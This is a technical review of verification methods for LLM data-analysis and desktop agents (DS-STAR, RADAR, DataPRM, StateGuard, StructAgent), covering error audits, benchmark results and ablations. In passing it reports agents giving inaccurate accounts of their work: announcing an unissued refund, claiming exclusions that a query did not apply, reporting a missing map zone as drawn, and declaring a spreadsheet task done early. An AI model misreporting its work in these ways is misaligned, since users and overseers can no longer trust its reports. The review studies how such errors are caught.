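*DS-STAR* (Yoon and Nam, 2025), a company post, reports that the DS-STAR system ranked first on DABStep's public leaderboard on 18 September 2025. DABStep has 450 questions about payment data, 378 of them hard. DS-STAR answered 45.2% of the hard ones correctly, compared with 41.0% for the next best system. It also led on KramaBench, where an agent must first find the right files (44.7% against 39.8%), and narrowly on DA-Code, a set of data science programming tasks (38.5% against 37.0%). Newer models have since scored higher, but the ablations are still informative.

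| Version of DS-STAR | Easy DABStep questions right | Hard DABStep questions right |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 87.5% | 45.2% |
| No file descriptions | 75.0% | 27.0% |
| No verifier, and the whole plan written at once | 83.3% | 34.7% |
| No router, so steps are only added | 79.2% | 40.0% |
| A much smaller model as verifier (Llama 3.1 8B) | 83.3% | 42.6% |
| Verifier sees only the question and the plan | 83.3% | 43.9% |

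Removing the verifier lowered the score on hard questions by more than ten points, but that version also lost step-by-step planning, in which the planner receives the result of one step before writing the next. The last row separates the two effects better. There, the verifier received neither the code nor its output, so it could not detect a wrong result, yet the system answered only five fewer of the 378 hard questions correctly. The verifier therefore probably helped mostly by signalling when the plan was long enough.

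The file descriptions mattered more than any other component, but they also made the system more expensive. DS-STAR cost $0.23 per question, while a simple agent with the same model cost $0.09.

### The audit of 580 failed runs

In *Fail Loudly*, Yan, Deng and colleagues (2026) ran DS-STAR on 1,054 tasks from the same three benchmarks, and 580 runs scored zero. DS-STAR made a silent error in 405 of these (69.8%) and delivered nothing in another 84. Unlike the airline agent that announced a refund it had never issued, DS-STAR had usually done the computation it reported, but the computation did not answer the question.

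The audit does not directly count the verifier's mistakes. DS-STAR delivers whatever it has after the last round, so some of the 405 results may never have received a "Yes" from the verifier.

One task was to place two top-five rankings side by side. Suppose one lists the rainiest towns and the other the windiest. The correct table has five rows, one for each rank, in order. The agent merged the rankings without a key, a column that determines which rows belong together. A merge without a key combines every row of one table with every row of the other, so the result had 5 × 5 = 25 rows. Each town appears five times, and only five rows pair towns of equal rank.

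The merge ran without an error, and the output contained both rankings under the right headings. A model asked whether the plan and code are sufficient could easily approve it. A program can detect the problem just by checking whether both inputs have several rows and the query lacks a pairing condition. RADAR, which Yan and colleagues built, rejects such a merge before it runs and requires either a key or an explicit statement that every combination is intended. On this task, the agent responded by pairing the entries in the two rankings by rank.

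Another programmed check limits how much a table can grow. *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* (2026) describes a merge of three files of geomagnetic readings that inflated the table 260-fold, because the files had no header row and the program treated the first readings as column names. A rule that allows at most fivefold growth caught the error without a model call. The 25-row merge is exactly at that limit, so the rule would allow it. Neither this rule nor RADAR's would catch the rainfall join, which had a key and added only one row.

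### Typed operations and execution records

DS-STAR's coder writes free-form Python, which prints the properties of the data as text that only a model can interpret. In RADAR, the agent uses eight typed operations, each with fixed fields. A program runs each operation and records the result.

| Operation | The agent specifies | The program records |
|---|---|---|
| Discover | a search for files | the paths found |
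| Bash | a shell command | its output and whether it succeeded |
| Scan | a file to load | source, columns, row count and a preview |
| UnionScan | several files to stack | the same, and which file each row came from |
| Probe | a table and some columns | how often each value occurs, ranges, share of blanks |
| Query | SQL code, input tables, a name for the result | the result's columns, row count and visible rows |
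| Python | code, inputs, a name for the result | values, printed output and files |
| Answer | the final result and its type | whether it meets the task's format |

If a query names its result T₃, the program links later operations that use T₃ to the columns and row count recorded for it. Before a query runs, the program checks it against a set of rules, skipping any rule that cannot interpret the query's form of SQL or lacks the necessary observations. One rule rejects a column name that occurs in none of the input tables. Each rejection includes the conflict, the relevant observations and hints for revising the query.

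Some findings lead to a warning instead. An empty result may be correct, so when a query returns no rows, the program checks the filter values and join keys and lets the agent decide. When SQL fails to run, a model may write a repair, but the program discards any repair that reads from different data sources than the original.

The rules that Yan and colleagues describe for this stage apply to SQL queries, so an agent that did the same merge in the Python operation would probably not trigger them.

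In RADAR, one agent plans and executes, and program code applies the checks. No second model accepts or rejects the results. DS-STAR does have a verifier role, but its only programmed check of individual operations is whether the code runs.

### When a missing value counts as evidence

Suppose the agent filters a table with country = 'United States', and that value has not turned up in anything it has seen so far. Whether the program should reject the query depends on how much of the column it has seen. RADAR requires a complete list of the column's values, which only Probe can supply:

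Complete(T, c) ⟺ 0 < d ≤ τ and |L| = |set(L)| = d

Here L is the list of values Probe returned for column c of table T, and set(L) is L without repeats. d is the number of distinct non-blank values in the column, and τ is the largest number of values the rule allows. The condition holds if L has no repeats and exactly d entries.

If Probe finds two distinct values and lists USA and Canada, the list is complete. No row can match 'United States', so RADAR rejects the query and returns the two values, and the agent can change the filter to 'USA'. If the column instead has 40 distinct values and the agent has seen only USA and Canada in a preview of the first rows, 'United States' may well occur further down. The list has two entries but d is 40, so the rule does not apply and the query runs.

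An example from Nam and colleagues shows how treating partial evidence as complete can lead to a wrong answer. A simple agent had to rank countries by the average value of a merchant's NexPay transactions. It wrongly concluded that NexPay did not occur in the data, assumed that the question was flawed, and dropped the filter, so its averages covered all card schemes. DS-STAR got the filter right because of its file descriptions, but these could also leave out a relevant value, since the analyzer is instructed to include only a few examples from large tables.

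A filter with no matches returns an empty table, which an agent may notice. The mistake is harder to spot when only one of several values fails to match. If 'United States' matched nothing, a query for customers in 'United States' or 'Canada' would return only the Canadian customers and look normal.

Even a complete list can only show that a value is absent. If the column contains both 'USA' and 'United States', a filter for 'United States' matches some rows and passes the rule, but it leaves out everyone recorded under 'USA'. The agent has to realise that both spellings refer to the same country and that the user wants both.

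### Fewer bad joins, but nearly as many scope errors

Yan and colleagues then compared the two systems on all 1,054 tasks, running both on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. They also tested one version of RADAR without its runtime validation and another without its evidence from the files, in which the agent began with only the files' metadata.

| | DS-STAR | RADAR | RADAR without validation | RADAR without file evidence |
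|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent errors | 405 | 289 | 377 | 409 |
| KramaBench score | 48.4 | 72.3 | 64.6 | 61.6 |
| DA-Code score | 46.4 | 52.9 | 50.6 | 48.9 |
| DABStep score | 32.9 | 52.4 | 42.2 | 44.2 |

The number of runs that delivered nothing also fell, from 84 to 24, so RADAR did not reduce silent errors by refusing to answer. Without validation, it made 88 more silent errors. Without file evidence, it made 120 more, about as many as DS-STAR, although its checks were still active. As in DS-STAR's ablation, information about the files mattered at least as much as checking.

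The mix of error types changed more than the total number of errors. Yan and colleagues assigned each silent error to one main type and reported most types as shares of delivered results. The counts below are calculated from those shares.

| Main error | DS-STAR | RADAR |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong scope or selection | 171 (17.6%) | 161 (15.6%) |
| Wrong transformation, such as a bad join | 120 (12.4%) | 38 (3.7%) |
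| Wrong calculation, wrong output or unsupported data | 114 (11.8%) | 90 (8.7%) |
| All silent errors | 405 (41.8%) | 289 (28.1%) |

Of the 116 silent errors that RADAR avoided, 82 were transformation errors and only ten were scope errors. Scope errors make up more than half of the silent errors that remain.

This is probably because a program can recognise many bad joins from the tables alone, but checking whether an agent has chosen the right files, period or customers requires knowing the question. *DAComp* (2025), a benchmark for data agents, describes an agent that left two required data sources out of its plan and analysed 9,073 records instead of 11,838. A later step can group and sum those records correctly, and its output would not show that almost a quarter of the data is missing.

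A program can detect some scope errors if the planner records the intended scope in a named field. *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that claimed in its explanation to have excluded trial accounts but ran a query that included them. If the planner had recorded that exclusion as a requirement, a program could check the query against it. A verifier that read only the explanation would miss the error because the explanation mentions the exclusion.

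*Business Truth, not SQL Accuracy* (2026) tested checks of this kind. Its system stores a definition of each business metric, and a program checks whether a query applied the required filters and period. The checks rejected none of 140 correct queries, but 14 of the 86 answers that passed during development were wrong, as were 8 of the 24 that passed in validation. Because the checks rely on the stored definitions, they also approve a query that follows a wrong definition.

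RADAR did worse than DS-STAR on the easy DABStep questions, with 80.6% accuracy against 86.1%. The gap is four questions out of 72, so it may be chance. Needless rejections could also contribute, but Yan and colleagues do not report how often their checks refused a correct operation.

### How far to trust the comparison

Yan and colleagues had an incentive to find faults in DS-STAR, since RADAR competes with it. The benchmarks' graders decided which runs scored zero, so the number of failures does not depend on the auditors' judgement. The auditors did have to judge the type of each error, and some cases could fit more than one type. For example, an agent that filters for the wrong country has selected the wrong rows, but it may have done so because it misunderstood a column. The audit also left out runs with partial credit, which can contain silent errors too.

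DS-STAR may have performed below its best in this test. It correctly answered 22.8% of the hard DABStep questions with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, whereas Nam and colleagues had reported 28.6% with DeepSeek-V3, an older model. One possible cause is the temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into a model's choice of words. Yan and colleagues set it to 0 for all systems, which nearly eliminates the randomness. To replace a wrong step, DS-STAR's router deletes it and has the planner write another, and with so little randomness the planner is more likely to repeat itself. However, the planner sees the latest result, so its input changes somewhat between attempts.

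RADAR's lead did not depend on one model, however. On KramaBench with GPT-5.6 Luna, it scored 73.8, compared with 53.0 for DS-STAR and 61.0 for the best of the other systems. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, all 104 KramaBench tasks cost $1.16 for RADAR and $3.47 for DS-STAR.

The two systems also differ in how they search for files, what information they give the agent about those files, and how the agent acts on the data. On DABStep, RADAR without validation still scored 9.3 points higher than DS-STAR, almost half of the full 19.5-point gap. On KramaBench, about two thirds of the gap remained without validation. The fall from 405 silent errors to 289 therefore can't be attributed to validation alone.

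The rise from 289 to 377 within RADAR is better evidence for checking, because the rest of the system stayed the same. But the ablation removed the checks, the feedback and the automatic repairs together, so it does not show whether the gain came from rejecting bad operations or mostly from warnings and repaired code.

### Training a model to score each step

RADAR's developers had to write a rule for each kind of conflict. Another approach is to train a process reward model, which scores the steps of an analysis. Such models were already common in mathematics, but Qiu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding the Scientific Process*, found that they worked poorly on data analysis. In a pilot test on part of DABStep, three of them were no better than a majority vote at choosing among several attempts.

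The general scorers made two kinds of mistake. They scored failed steps as correct, as when an agent reported that it had drawn a 5.5 km risk zone on a map and saved the image, but the zone was missing from the image. They also gave low scores to harmless exploration. An agent that guesses a column name and gets an error message learns something about the file, and often goes on to find the right answer.

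Qiu and colleagues trained a small model, DataPRM, that can run code on the data and consult documents and images before scoring each step. A correct step gets 1, a mistake the agent can recover from gets 0.5, and one that leads to a dead end gets 0.

For the training data, a larger model attempted each question four times. The researchers kept each set of four only if the final answers differed, so that most sets would contain instructive mistakes. DeepSeek-V3.2 then scored the steps using examples that people had checked, and this produced more than 7,000 training items. In 100 spot checks, people agreed with 86% of its scores. DataPRM therefore learned from some wrong labels, but filtering the data more strictly did not improve its choices among 16 attempts.

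In the main test, Qwen3-235B made 16 attempts at each DABStep question, and each method chose one of them.

| Method of choosing | Chosen answers right |
|---|---|
| GenPRM, a general scorer (32 billion parameters) | 34.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 as judge | 36.9% |
| Majority vote | 38.0% |
| Qwen3-235B judging its own attempts | 39.8% |
| DataPRM (4 billion parameters) | 40.9% |

DataPRM's choices were right on 13 more of the 450 questions than the majority vote's, and on five more than Qwen3's. Those gains are small, but DataPRM matched a judge almost sixty times larger. Running code helped most when there were few attempts to choose from. It raised accuracy from 33.8% to 36.7% with four attempts, but by less than one point with 16. The score of 0.5 for recoverable mistakes added about another point with 16 attempts.

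Averaging the step scores can hide a serious error, as in the satellite proposal, and can even rank the worse run higher. Over eight steps, a run with one fatal error averages 0.875, while a run with three recoverable mistakes that the agent later corrects averages 0.81. Qiu and colleagues trained an agent using the average of DataPRM's step scores, weighted equally with whether the final answer was right. The agent did better than one trained on final answers alone.

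DataPRM did not help an agent that builds prediction models for Kaggle competitions. In *AdaPRA*, Naik, Chari and colleagues (2026) gave the agent DataPRM's feedback as it worked, and the agent's average leaderboard position fell from the 61st percentile to the 55th on easier tasks and from the 26th to the 23rd on harder ones. This was another test by the developers of a rival system, and Qiu and colleagues had not designed DataPRM for tasks that involve training models.

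The rival system uses Claude Sonnet 4.6, a far larger model, to review the agent's work at intervals and run its own tests on the files. In one task the agent had to recognise spoken commands, but a wrong file path made every test recording load as silence. The agent labelled all 158,538 clips "unknown", and its trace contained no sign of a problem. The reviewer calculated that the predicted probabilities were identical for every clip and identified the wrong path as the cause.

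With this reviewer, the agent reached the 69th percentile on easier tasks and the 36th on harder ones. When Naik and colleagues let the reviewer read the files but not run code, the agent reached the 63rd and 32nd. The difference on the harder tasks could be due to chance. In a separate test with one attempt per task, reviewing every ten turns worked better than every five or twenty, perhaps because frequent reviews interrupt the agent and rare ones come too late.

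## StateGuard, which finds results that later changes made invalid

RADAR checks a query before it runs, and DataPRM scores a step when it ends. A result can pass both checks and still become wrong later if the user changes an assumption behind it. The old result stays in the agent's workspace under the same name, and the agent can reuse it without getting an error message. *StateGuard* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that records which assumptions each result depends on, so that the agent can recompute results that are no longer valid.

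### An investment return that went out of date

In the paper's main example, an agent must calculate the internal rate of return, the yearly rate an investment earns, for a company called Macrohard. The agent's early results use the original cost of goods and a rule to round to the nearest thousand. The task then changes the cost of goods to 0.62, presumably as a share of revenue. An agent working alone kept using results based on the old cost, and its final rate of return was wrong.

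For example, suppose revenue is $10 million, the original cost share is 0.60, and investors who put in $3.2 million receive the whole gross profit a year later.

| | Cost share 0.60 | Cost share 0.62 |
|---|---|---|
| Gross profit | $4.0 million | $3.8 million |
| Rate of return | 4.0 / 3.2 − 1 = 25% | 3.8 / 3.2 − 1 = 18.75% |

If the agent updates the cost share but reuses the gross profit saved in its workspace, it reports 25%. A verifier could have correctly approved the gross profit when the agent first calculated it, but would have to check it again after the revision to catch the error. Deleting all the old figures is not a good solution, because the user may later ask how much the revision changed the return.

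### The state record

StateGuard divides an analysis into stages and keeps a record of each:

Sₖ = (Iₖ, Cₖ, Vₖ, Nₖ, Rₖ)

Suppose S1 set the cost share, S2 calculated the gross profit and S3 the return. The revision then becomes S4.

| Field | What it holds | S4 in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Issue (I) | the question at this stage | apply the revised cost of goods |
| Constraints (C) | conditions the result must meet, some with code that tests them | the cost share is 0.62 |
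| Versioned variables (V) | each value, with the state it belongs to | cost_share, version S4: 0.62 |
| Conclusions (N) | findings that later stages may use | the gross profit needs recalculating |
| Relations (R) | links to earlier states | invalidates S1 |

The record now has two versions of the cost share, 0.60 from S1 and 0.62 from S4. The system can still use the first to answer a later question about the original plan.

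There are five relations:

| Relation | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Init | no earlier state is suitable to build on | set the cost share |
| Progress | continues the state just before | calculate the gross profit from the cost share |
| Branch | continues from an earlier state | go back to the gross profit to estimate tax |
| Invalidate | changes an assumption, so the new branch does not inherit the old result | revise the cost share |
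| Combine | uses two or more earlier states | compare the returns before and after the revision |

A program can assign "progress", "branch" and "combine" from the number and positions of the linked states, but assigning "invalidate" requires a language model to detect that an assumption has changed.

### One agent and a small manager

A single agent does all the analysis and gives the answer. A separate language model, the manager, keeps the record but doesn't plan the task. It is a version of Qwen3-8B (8 billion parameters) that Liao and colleagues trained for the job. An ordinary program, the harness, carries out the manager's decisions and rejects any that come in the wrong order.

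When a task consists of a series of questions, each question gets its own state:

1. The manager reads the new question and drafts a state with the issue, the constraints and the likely relations. The harness shows the agent the related earlier states as a hint.
2. The agent works on the question. The manager then adds the variables and conclusions to the draft.
3. The manager checks the draft. It can confirm that a tool call ran, inspect or compile the agent's code, run a small program of its own on the data, and load an earlier state.
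4. If it has concrete evidence of an error, it orders a repair. It names the affected variables and explains the faulty reasoning, but may not supply code or an answer. A heavier repair also deletes the invalid variables from the workspace, so the agent has to compute them again.
5. If it finds no error, the harness commits the state, and nobody can change it afterwards.

The manager can order up to three repairs per state. If they fail, the harness can return to an earlier valid state or abandon the current one.

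The manager is a separate verifier, but it also writes the record that later checks rely on, so it can misread a value and then approve its own entry. StructAgent, the next case, has stricter rules about which components may write to the state. StateGuard's hints are also weaker than VeriMAP's rejections, because they are marked as for reference only and the agent may ignore them.

Liao and colleagues trained the manager on 3,000 example runs, many with a deliberately changed assumption, and then with reinforcement learning, which rewards good decisions. One part of the reward makes the manager cautious. It gains 1 point for correctly repairing an error or for leaving a sound result alone. It loses 1 point for an unnecessary repair, but only 0.3 for missing an error. Let p be the probability that there is an error, and assume that any repair of a real error succeeds. Repairing then has the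 higher expected reward when

p − (1 − p) > (1 − p) − 0.3p

which means p must be above 0.61. If a repair would only partly work, it earns 0.2 instead of 1 and p must be above 0.8. The reward therefore favours a low false rejection rate over a low false acceptance rate, which is reasonable when most results are right.

### Tracing a change without a language model

A program can find some outdated results by itself. *Fine-Grained Lineage for Safer Notebook Interactions* (Macke, Gong and colleagues, 2020) describes such a program for notebooks, documents in which analysts run blocks of code in any order. The program marks a variable as stale if any variable it depends on is newer or stale. In the Macrohard example, the agent computed the gross profit at step 2 and changed the cost share at step 4, so the gross profit is stale. The return depends on the gross profit, so it is stale too. The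 program found potential errors of this kind in 117 of 666 recorded sessions by human users.

Applying the rule takes no judgement, but it works only if the variable changes. If the user announces the new cost in a sentence and the agent types 0.62 directly into a new formula, the old variable stays the same and the program finds no stale results. StateGuard's manager reads the sentence, so it might notice the change.

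Some conclusions stay true when a fact they depend on changes. Macrohard, for example, keeps more than 30% of its revenue as gross profit with either cost share. *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?* (Chae, Luo and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens with a simulated supply-chain assistant that stored yes-or-no conclusions. After a fact was corrected, only about a quarter of the conclusions that depended on it were wrong. Leaving a wrong conclusion in memory lowered accuracy on later questions from 99.6% to 90.7%.

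An incomplete record of dependencies can sometimes still find most outdated conclusions. Chae and colleagues had a language model record only the facts that materially supported each conclusion. In the longest chains, the recorded links reached only half of the dependent conclusions but at least 95% of the outdated ones. A random choice of the same number of links reached about two thirds. The selective record works because the recorded facts usually settle the conclusion, whatever happens to the others. But a change in either revenue or cost changes gross profit, so the record needs both of those links.

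Once results are linked to what they depend on, a program can withdraw those that are no longer valid. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons*, tested this on agents that publish software and data and remember which items have passed a check. Their system, Tether, stores each verdict with the exact versions it depends on. Before the agent reads a verdict, a program follows the links and marks the verdict as unsettled if anything it depends on has failed or has a newer version. With Tether, the agent published 0.3% of the items that had a failure in their chain of dependencies, compared with 62% when its memory had no links. It also made 37% fewer checks than an agent that rechecked everything. But when users mentioned the dependencies and the verdicts in separate conversations, Tether missed links, and the agent published between 9% and 22% of the items with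 such failures.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, trace the idea to the truth maintenance systems of the 1970s and 1980s, which stored the reasons for each belief and withdrew the belief when a reason failed. In their test, turning off the step that passes a change along the links raised the number of wrong answers from 3 to 11 out of 300. That difference could be due to chance, and they supplied the links in advance.

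### Long analyses and the contamination rate

StateGuard's main test was LongDS, a benchmark built from public data-analysis notebooks (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026, *LongDS-Bench*). It has 68 tasks with about 33 questions each. Users revise definitions, try out temporary assumptions and return to earlier versions. On average, a question depends on something as far as 11 questions back.

The five models in the original study correctly answered 44% of the questions that set up something new, but 32% of those that revised a definition, 29% of those with a temporary assumption and 22% of those that returned to an earlier version. A question's position in the task probably explains part of the difference, since accuracy fell by almost 47 points between the first and last tenth of a task. The most common error was a correct step that used a wrong earlier result. Some of those results were out of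 date, and others had been wrong from the start.

Xu and colleagues also tried clearing all variables once during a task but keeping the conversation. This helped slightly where the agent had been doing badly but hurt considerably where it had been doing well, so an agent needs to know which results to discard.

Liao and colleagues define the dependency contamination rate to measure how errors spread. It is the error rate of results with at least one wrong predecessor, minus the error rate of results whose predecessors are all correct. Results without predecessors do not count. If 4 of 5 results with a wrong predecessor are wrong, and 2 of 10 with only correct predecessors are wrong, the rate is 80 − 20 = 60 percentage points.

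A high rate does not prove that errors spread. Suppose an agent gets 10% of results wrong in an easy task and 90% in a hard one, and each error is independent of the one before:

| | Results after a wrong one | Of these, wrong | Results after a right one | Of these, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy task | 10 | 1 | 90 | 9 |
| Hard task | 90 | 81 | 10 | 9 |
| Both | 100 | 82 | 100 | 18 |

The contamination rate is 82 − 18 = 64 points, even though no error caused another. Differences of this sort occur in LongDS, where DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered 71% of the education questions correctly but only 15% of the business questions.

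### Higher scores, similar contamination

Liao and colleagues published their results in September 2026.

| Agent's model | LongDS, alone | LongDS, with StateGuard | Contamination, alone | Contamination, with StateGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 47.1% | 54.1% | 55.3 | 51.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 44.3% | 53.2% | 60.6 | 56.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 44.5% | 54.1% | 62.6 | 56.7 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 35.9% | 44.4% | 58.1 | 55.5 |
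| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 5.1% | 7.7% | 41.9 | 38.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.5% | 4.6% | 52.6 | 52.5 |

The comparison within each row is more reliable than the scores, since Xu and colleagues had measured only 32% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Liao and colleagues report a 95% confidence interval of 1.7 to 14.1 points for that model's gain. Its score on the hard DABStep questions rose from 25.7% to 30.4%, but in that test the agent was allowed up to 15 steps with StateGuard and only 10 without it. About a fifth of the runs with StateGuard used more than 10 steps.

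DeepSeek-V4-Pro's contamination rate on LongDS fell by only six points, so a wrong predecessor still predicted a later error almost as strongly as before. Some of that fall may come from the tasks becoming more alike in difficulty, since the model's score on business questions, for instance, rose from 15% to 34%. Most of the benefit probably came from having fewer wrong results to pass on.

The manager's activity supports this reading. Of the 1,863 hints it gave on LongDS, 1,827 supplied earlier states and only 36 pointed out an error. It also seems to have marked few results as invalid. "Combine", "progress" and "branch" made up 93% of the relations it recorded, leaving about 170 for "init" and "invalidate" together. LongDS has about 570 questions that revise an earlier definition, though the manager may have recorded some of these as "combine". StateGuard therefore appears to have worked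 mainly by reminding the agent of the right earlier results, and much less by finding outdated ones.

The reminders could also do harm. With StateGuard, 350 answers changed from wrong to right and 140 from right to wrong. Some of these changes are due to chance, because an agent does not work exactly the same way each time. Liao and colleagues traced 73 errors through StateGuard, including 23 where the agent directly reused a wrong value from the record. In one task about a survey, the manager had saved wrong counts of job listings to the record. It later retrieved them as the correct earlier results to use, and the agent divided by them.

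The manager made about 135 model calls per LongDS task at 18 seconds each, so the agent had to wait roughly 40 minutes.

### Managers that made the agent worse

Liao and colleagues also tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro with weaker versions of the manager.

| Manager | LongDS | Contamination | Hard DABStep questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 54.1% | 56.7 | 30.4% |
| Supervised training only | 51.8% | 59.9 | 24.9% |
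| Untrained, with full instructions | 47.5% | 61.5 | 25.9% |
| None | 44.5% | 62.6 | 25.7% |
| Untrained, with free-form memory | 43.2% | 63.8 | 25.7% |
| Untrained, without maintained states | 40.8% | 68.5 | 21.2% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 31.7% | 72.9 | 14.0% |

With each of the bottom three managers, the agent scored lower on LongDS than it did alone. The drop with free-form memory is small enough that it could be chance. The manager without maintained states, which had no tools and received only the agent's latest steps, lowered the scores on both benchmarks.

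The manager that skipped supervised training did the most damage. It cut the agent's share of right answers from 44.5% to 31.7%, a net loss equal to 29% of the answers the agent had got right alone, even though the agent was free to ignore the hints. In the reliability arithmetic, this is the case where a verifier spoils more right results than it repairs wrong ones.

The paper attributes StateGuard's gains to explicit states and validity checks rather than to extra model capacity or general memory. The ablations only partly support this. The free-form version scored 10.9 points below the full system, but 6.6 of those points are due to its manager being untrained. It scored 4.3 points below the untrained manager that had full instructions. The free-form version also kept the record's fields, the relations and the checking tools, and lost only the instructions for using them. The version without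 maintained states lost its memory, tools and repairs together. No ablation removed only the version labels or only the "invalidate" relation, so we don't know how much dependency tracing contributes.

### Why weaker agents gained less

The four strongest models gained between 7 and 10 points on LongDS, while the two smaller Qwen models in the results table gained less than 3. Liao and colleagues explain that the manager preserves and checks an agent's progress but can't do the analysis. Qwen3-8B answered 3.5% of the questions correctly by itself, so there were very few correct results to preserve. The small models' limited context also leaves less room for long tasks.

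The comparison is less clear in relative terms. Qwen3-30B-A3B's score rose by half and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's by about a fifth, but Qwen's score was so low that its gain is only a few dozen answers.

The manager started out as Qwen3-8B, the same model that did so badly as an agent. Without training but with full instructions, it raised DeepSeek-V4-Pro's score by three points, and with training it raised the score by almost ten. A model can therefore keep useful records for an agent whose analysis it could not do itself. It is less certain that such a small model can also judge that analysis, since it gave only 36 warnings in 2,225 questions and the agent still got nearly half of the questions wrong.

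## StructAgent, in which only the verifier can record progress

*StructAgent* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for operating a desktop computer. It restricts which component may record progress more strictly than StateGuard does. The planner and the executor can claim that a step is finished, but the requirement stays open until the verifier confirms it.

The agent sees screenshots and a text list of the buttons, fields and labels on the screen. The executor, which the paper calls the actor, clicks and types. It can also call tools, for example to change spreadsheet cells directly.

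### Pending, verified or invalidated

The state has three parts:

s = (requirements, useful values, verified evidence)

In one of the paper's examples, the agent has to save an image from an attached document and make it the desktop wallpaper. Halfway through, the state might look like this:

| Part | What it holds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | results the task needs, each with a status | the image is saved as a file: verified; the image is the wallpaper: pending |
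| Useful values | details that later steps need | the path of the image file |
| Verified evidence | what the verifier found | the output of a command that lists the file |

A language model writes the requirements at the start, using the request and the first screenshot. It is instructed to list only results whose loss would force the agent to redo other work, so saving the image qualifies but opening a menu does not.

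Every requirement starts as pending. If σ is its status before an attempt and d is the verifier's decision afterwards, the new status σ′ is:

| Decision d | New status σ′ |
|---|---|
| confirms the requirement | verified |
| finds evidence against it | invalidated |
| anything else | σ, as before |

The last row covers weak or missing evidence and verifier replies that the program can't read. The planner chooses its next step based on this record, so it doesn't have to infer what is finished from the whole trace.

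In StructAgent, an ordinary program keeps the record and applies the rule, whereas in TeamBench the operating system enforces each role's access rights. The rule covers only the statuses in the record. According to the StructAgent paper's appendix, tools that extract information for the executor can also add facts to the record, so a wrong value may get in without a verdict from the verifier.

### The image that was not on disk

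In the wallpaper task, the executor appeared to export the image by clicking through the program. The verifier found no exported file, so the requirement stayed pending and the agent had to try again. When a shell command later found the extracted image on disk, the verifier marked the requirement verified, and the planner moved on to the wallpaper.

The verifier is a language model. It sees up to five screenshots, the text list of screen elements and the executor's last eight responses, so it does read the executor's account. It can also request one read-only check of a result that the screen may not show. There are seven kinds:

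- searching a file for a text pattern;
- comparing the browser's current address with the expected one;
- looking for an element in the text list;
- reading spreadsheet cells, formulas and formats;
- reading the text and formatting of a document;
- reading the contents of slides;
- running one of a few permitted shell commands, such as a test of whether a file exists.

A program validates the request and runs it. If the result is definite, it overrides the verifier's reading of the screen; otherwise, that reading is used. Although a program runs the check, a model selects what to check. If the check covers only whether a file exists, a file containing the wrong image will pass.

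When the planner claims that the task is complete, another model call, the final auditor, tries to refute the claim. It receives the request, the screen and the evidence accepted so far, but not the planner's reasoning. In one task, the agent had to enter the host cities of 21 conferences in a spreadsheet. It claimed to be finished after eight, and the auditor rejected the claim. The agent then filled in the rest and passed the grader. The same model working alone left 19 cells blank and pasted a search query into one.

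### Two points better than the best rival

Wu and colleagues tested StructAgent on OSWorld-Verified, a benchmark of tasks in ordinary desktop programs. They also ran three other frameworks, Agent S3, OS-Symphony and VLAA-GUI, with the same Qwen models and 100-step limit.

| Tasks completed | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3.5-27B | MiniMax-M3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 27.0% | 31.6% | 75.2% |
| VLAA-GUI | 40.2% | 48.2% | not tested |
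| OS-Symphony | 43.3% | 52.8% | not tested |
| Agent S3 | 40.8% | 60.2% | not tested |
| StructAgent | 46.9% | 62.2% | 78.9% |

StructAgent nearly doubled the score of Qwen3.5-27B, from 31.6% to 62.2%. But it adds planning, memory, tools and failure recovery as well as a verifier, and any of these could have contributed to the gain. Agent S3 reached 60.2% with the same model. According to the paper, rival agents such as Agent S3 also plan, recover from failures and do some checking, but they have no shared state that only a verifier can update. The two-point lead over Agent S3 is therefore better evidence about this design than the 31-point gain over the model alone.

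The model's score without a framework may also be too low. Qwen, which develops the model, reports 56.2% for it on the same benchmark. StructAgent's gain over that score would be six points. Scores on the benchmark depend heavily on the set-up, and a user on Qwen's page for the 9B model reports a score far from the published one.

StructAgent's two-point lead over Agent S3 amounts to about seven tasks out of roughly 360, and each system was run only once, so the lead could easily be chance. The results also vary by type of task. StructAgent completed 66% of the presentation tasks, compared with 42% for Agent S3, and 77% of the spreadsheet tasks, compared with 72%. But it completed 44.5% of the tasks that involve several programs, like the wallpaper task, compared with 54% for Agent S3.

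Wu and colleagues credit the gains in office programs partly to checks on cells and documents. Yet their analysis found that the verifier relied more on screenshots in those programs than in the code editor or system settings. The executor's commands for editing cells and slides directly are at least as likely an explanation for the gains.

No ablation removes the rule that only the verifier can record progress, and nobody has measured how much that rule contributes. The only component ablation used a version of StructAgent that plays Minecraft, where a program checks progress by counting items in the player's inventory. With the same kind of verification, changing how the agent retrieved plans from memory raised its successes on iron-tool tasks from 0 to 11 out of 17, so planning knowledge made a large difference there.

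MiniMax-M3 gained less than the Qwen models, rising from 75.2% to 78.9%. It already completed three quarters of the tasks without StructAgent, so there were fewer failures to correct. *StateAct* (Yang, Jian and colleagues, 2026) reports an even smaller gain for Claude Opus 4.8, from 77.3% to 78.4%, using another system that checks saved files and application data. StructAgent's 78.9% was the best result for an open model when the paper appeared in July 2026. By August, Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) listed Claude Fable 5 at 86.0% without a framework and the best agent at 90.2%.

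### More finished tasks recognised, but no more errors caught

Wu and colleagues also tested the verifier separately. They had two verifiers judge whether the task was complete in each of 354 runs by Qwen3.5-27B. One could use the structured checks, and the other had only screenshots. The benchmark's grader supplied the correct verdicts.

Structured evidence raised recall, the share of completed tasks that the verifier recognised, from 0.67 with screenshots to 0.81. Precision, the share of approvals that were right, stayed about the same. The paper's F1 scores of 0.70 and 0.76 imply a precision of about 0.73 with screenshots and 0.72 with structured evidence.

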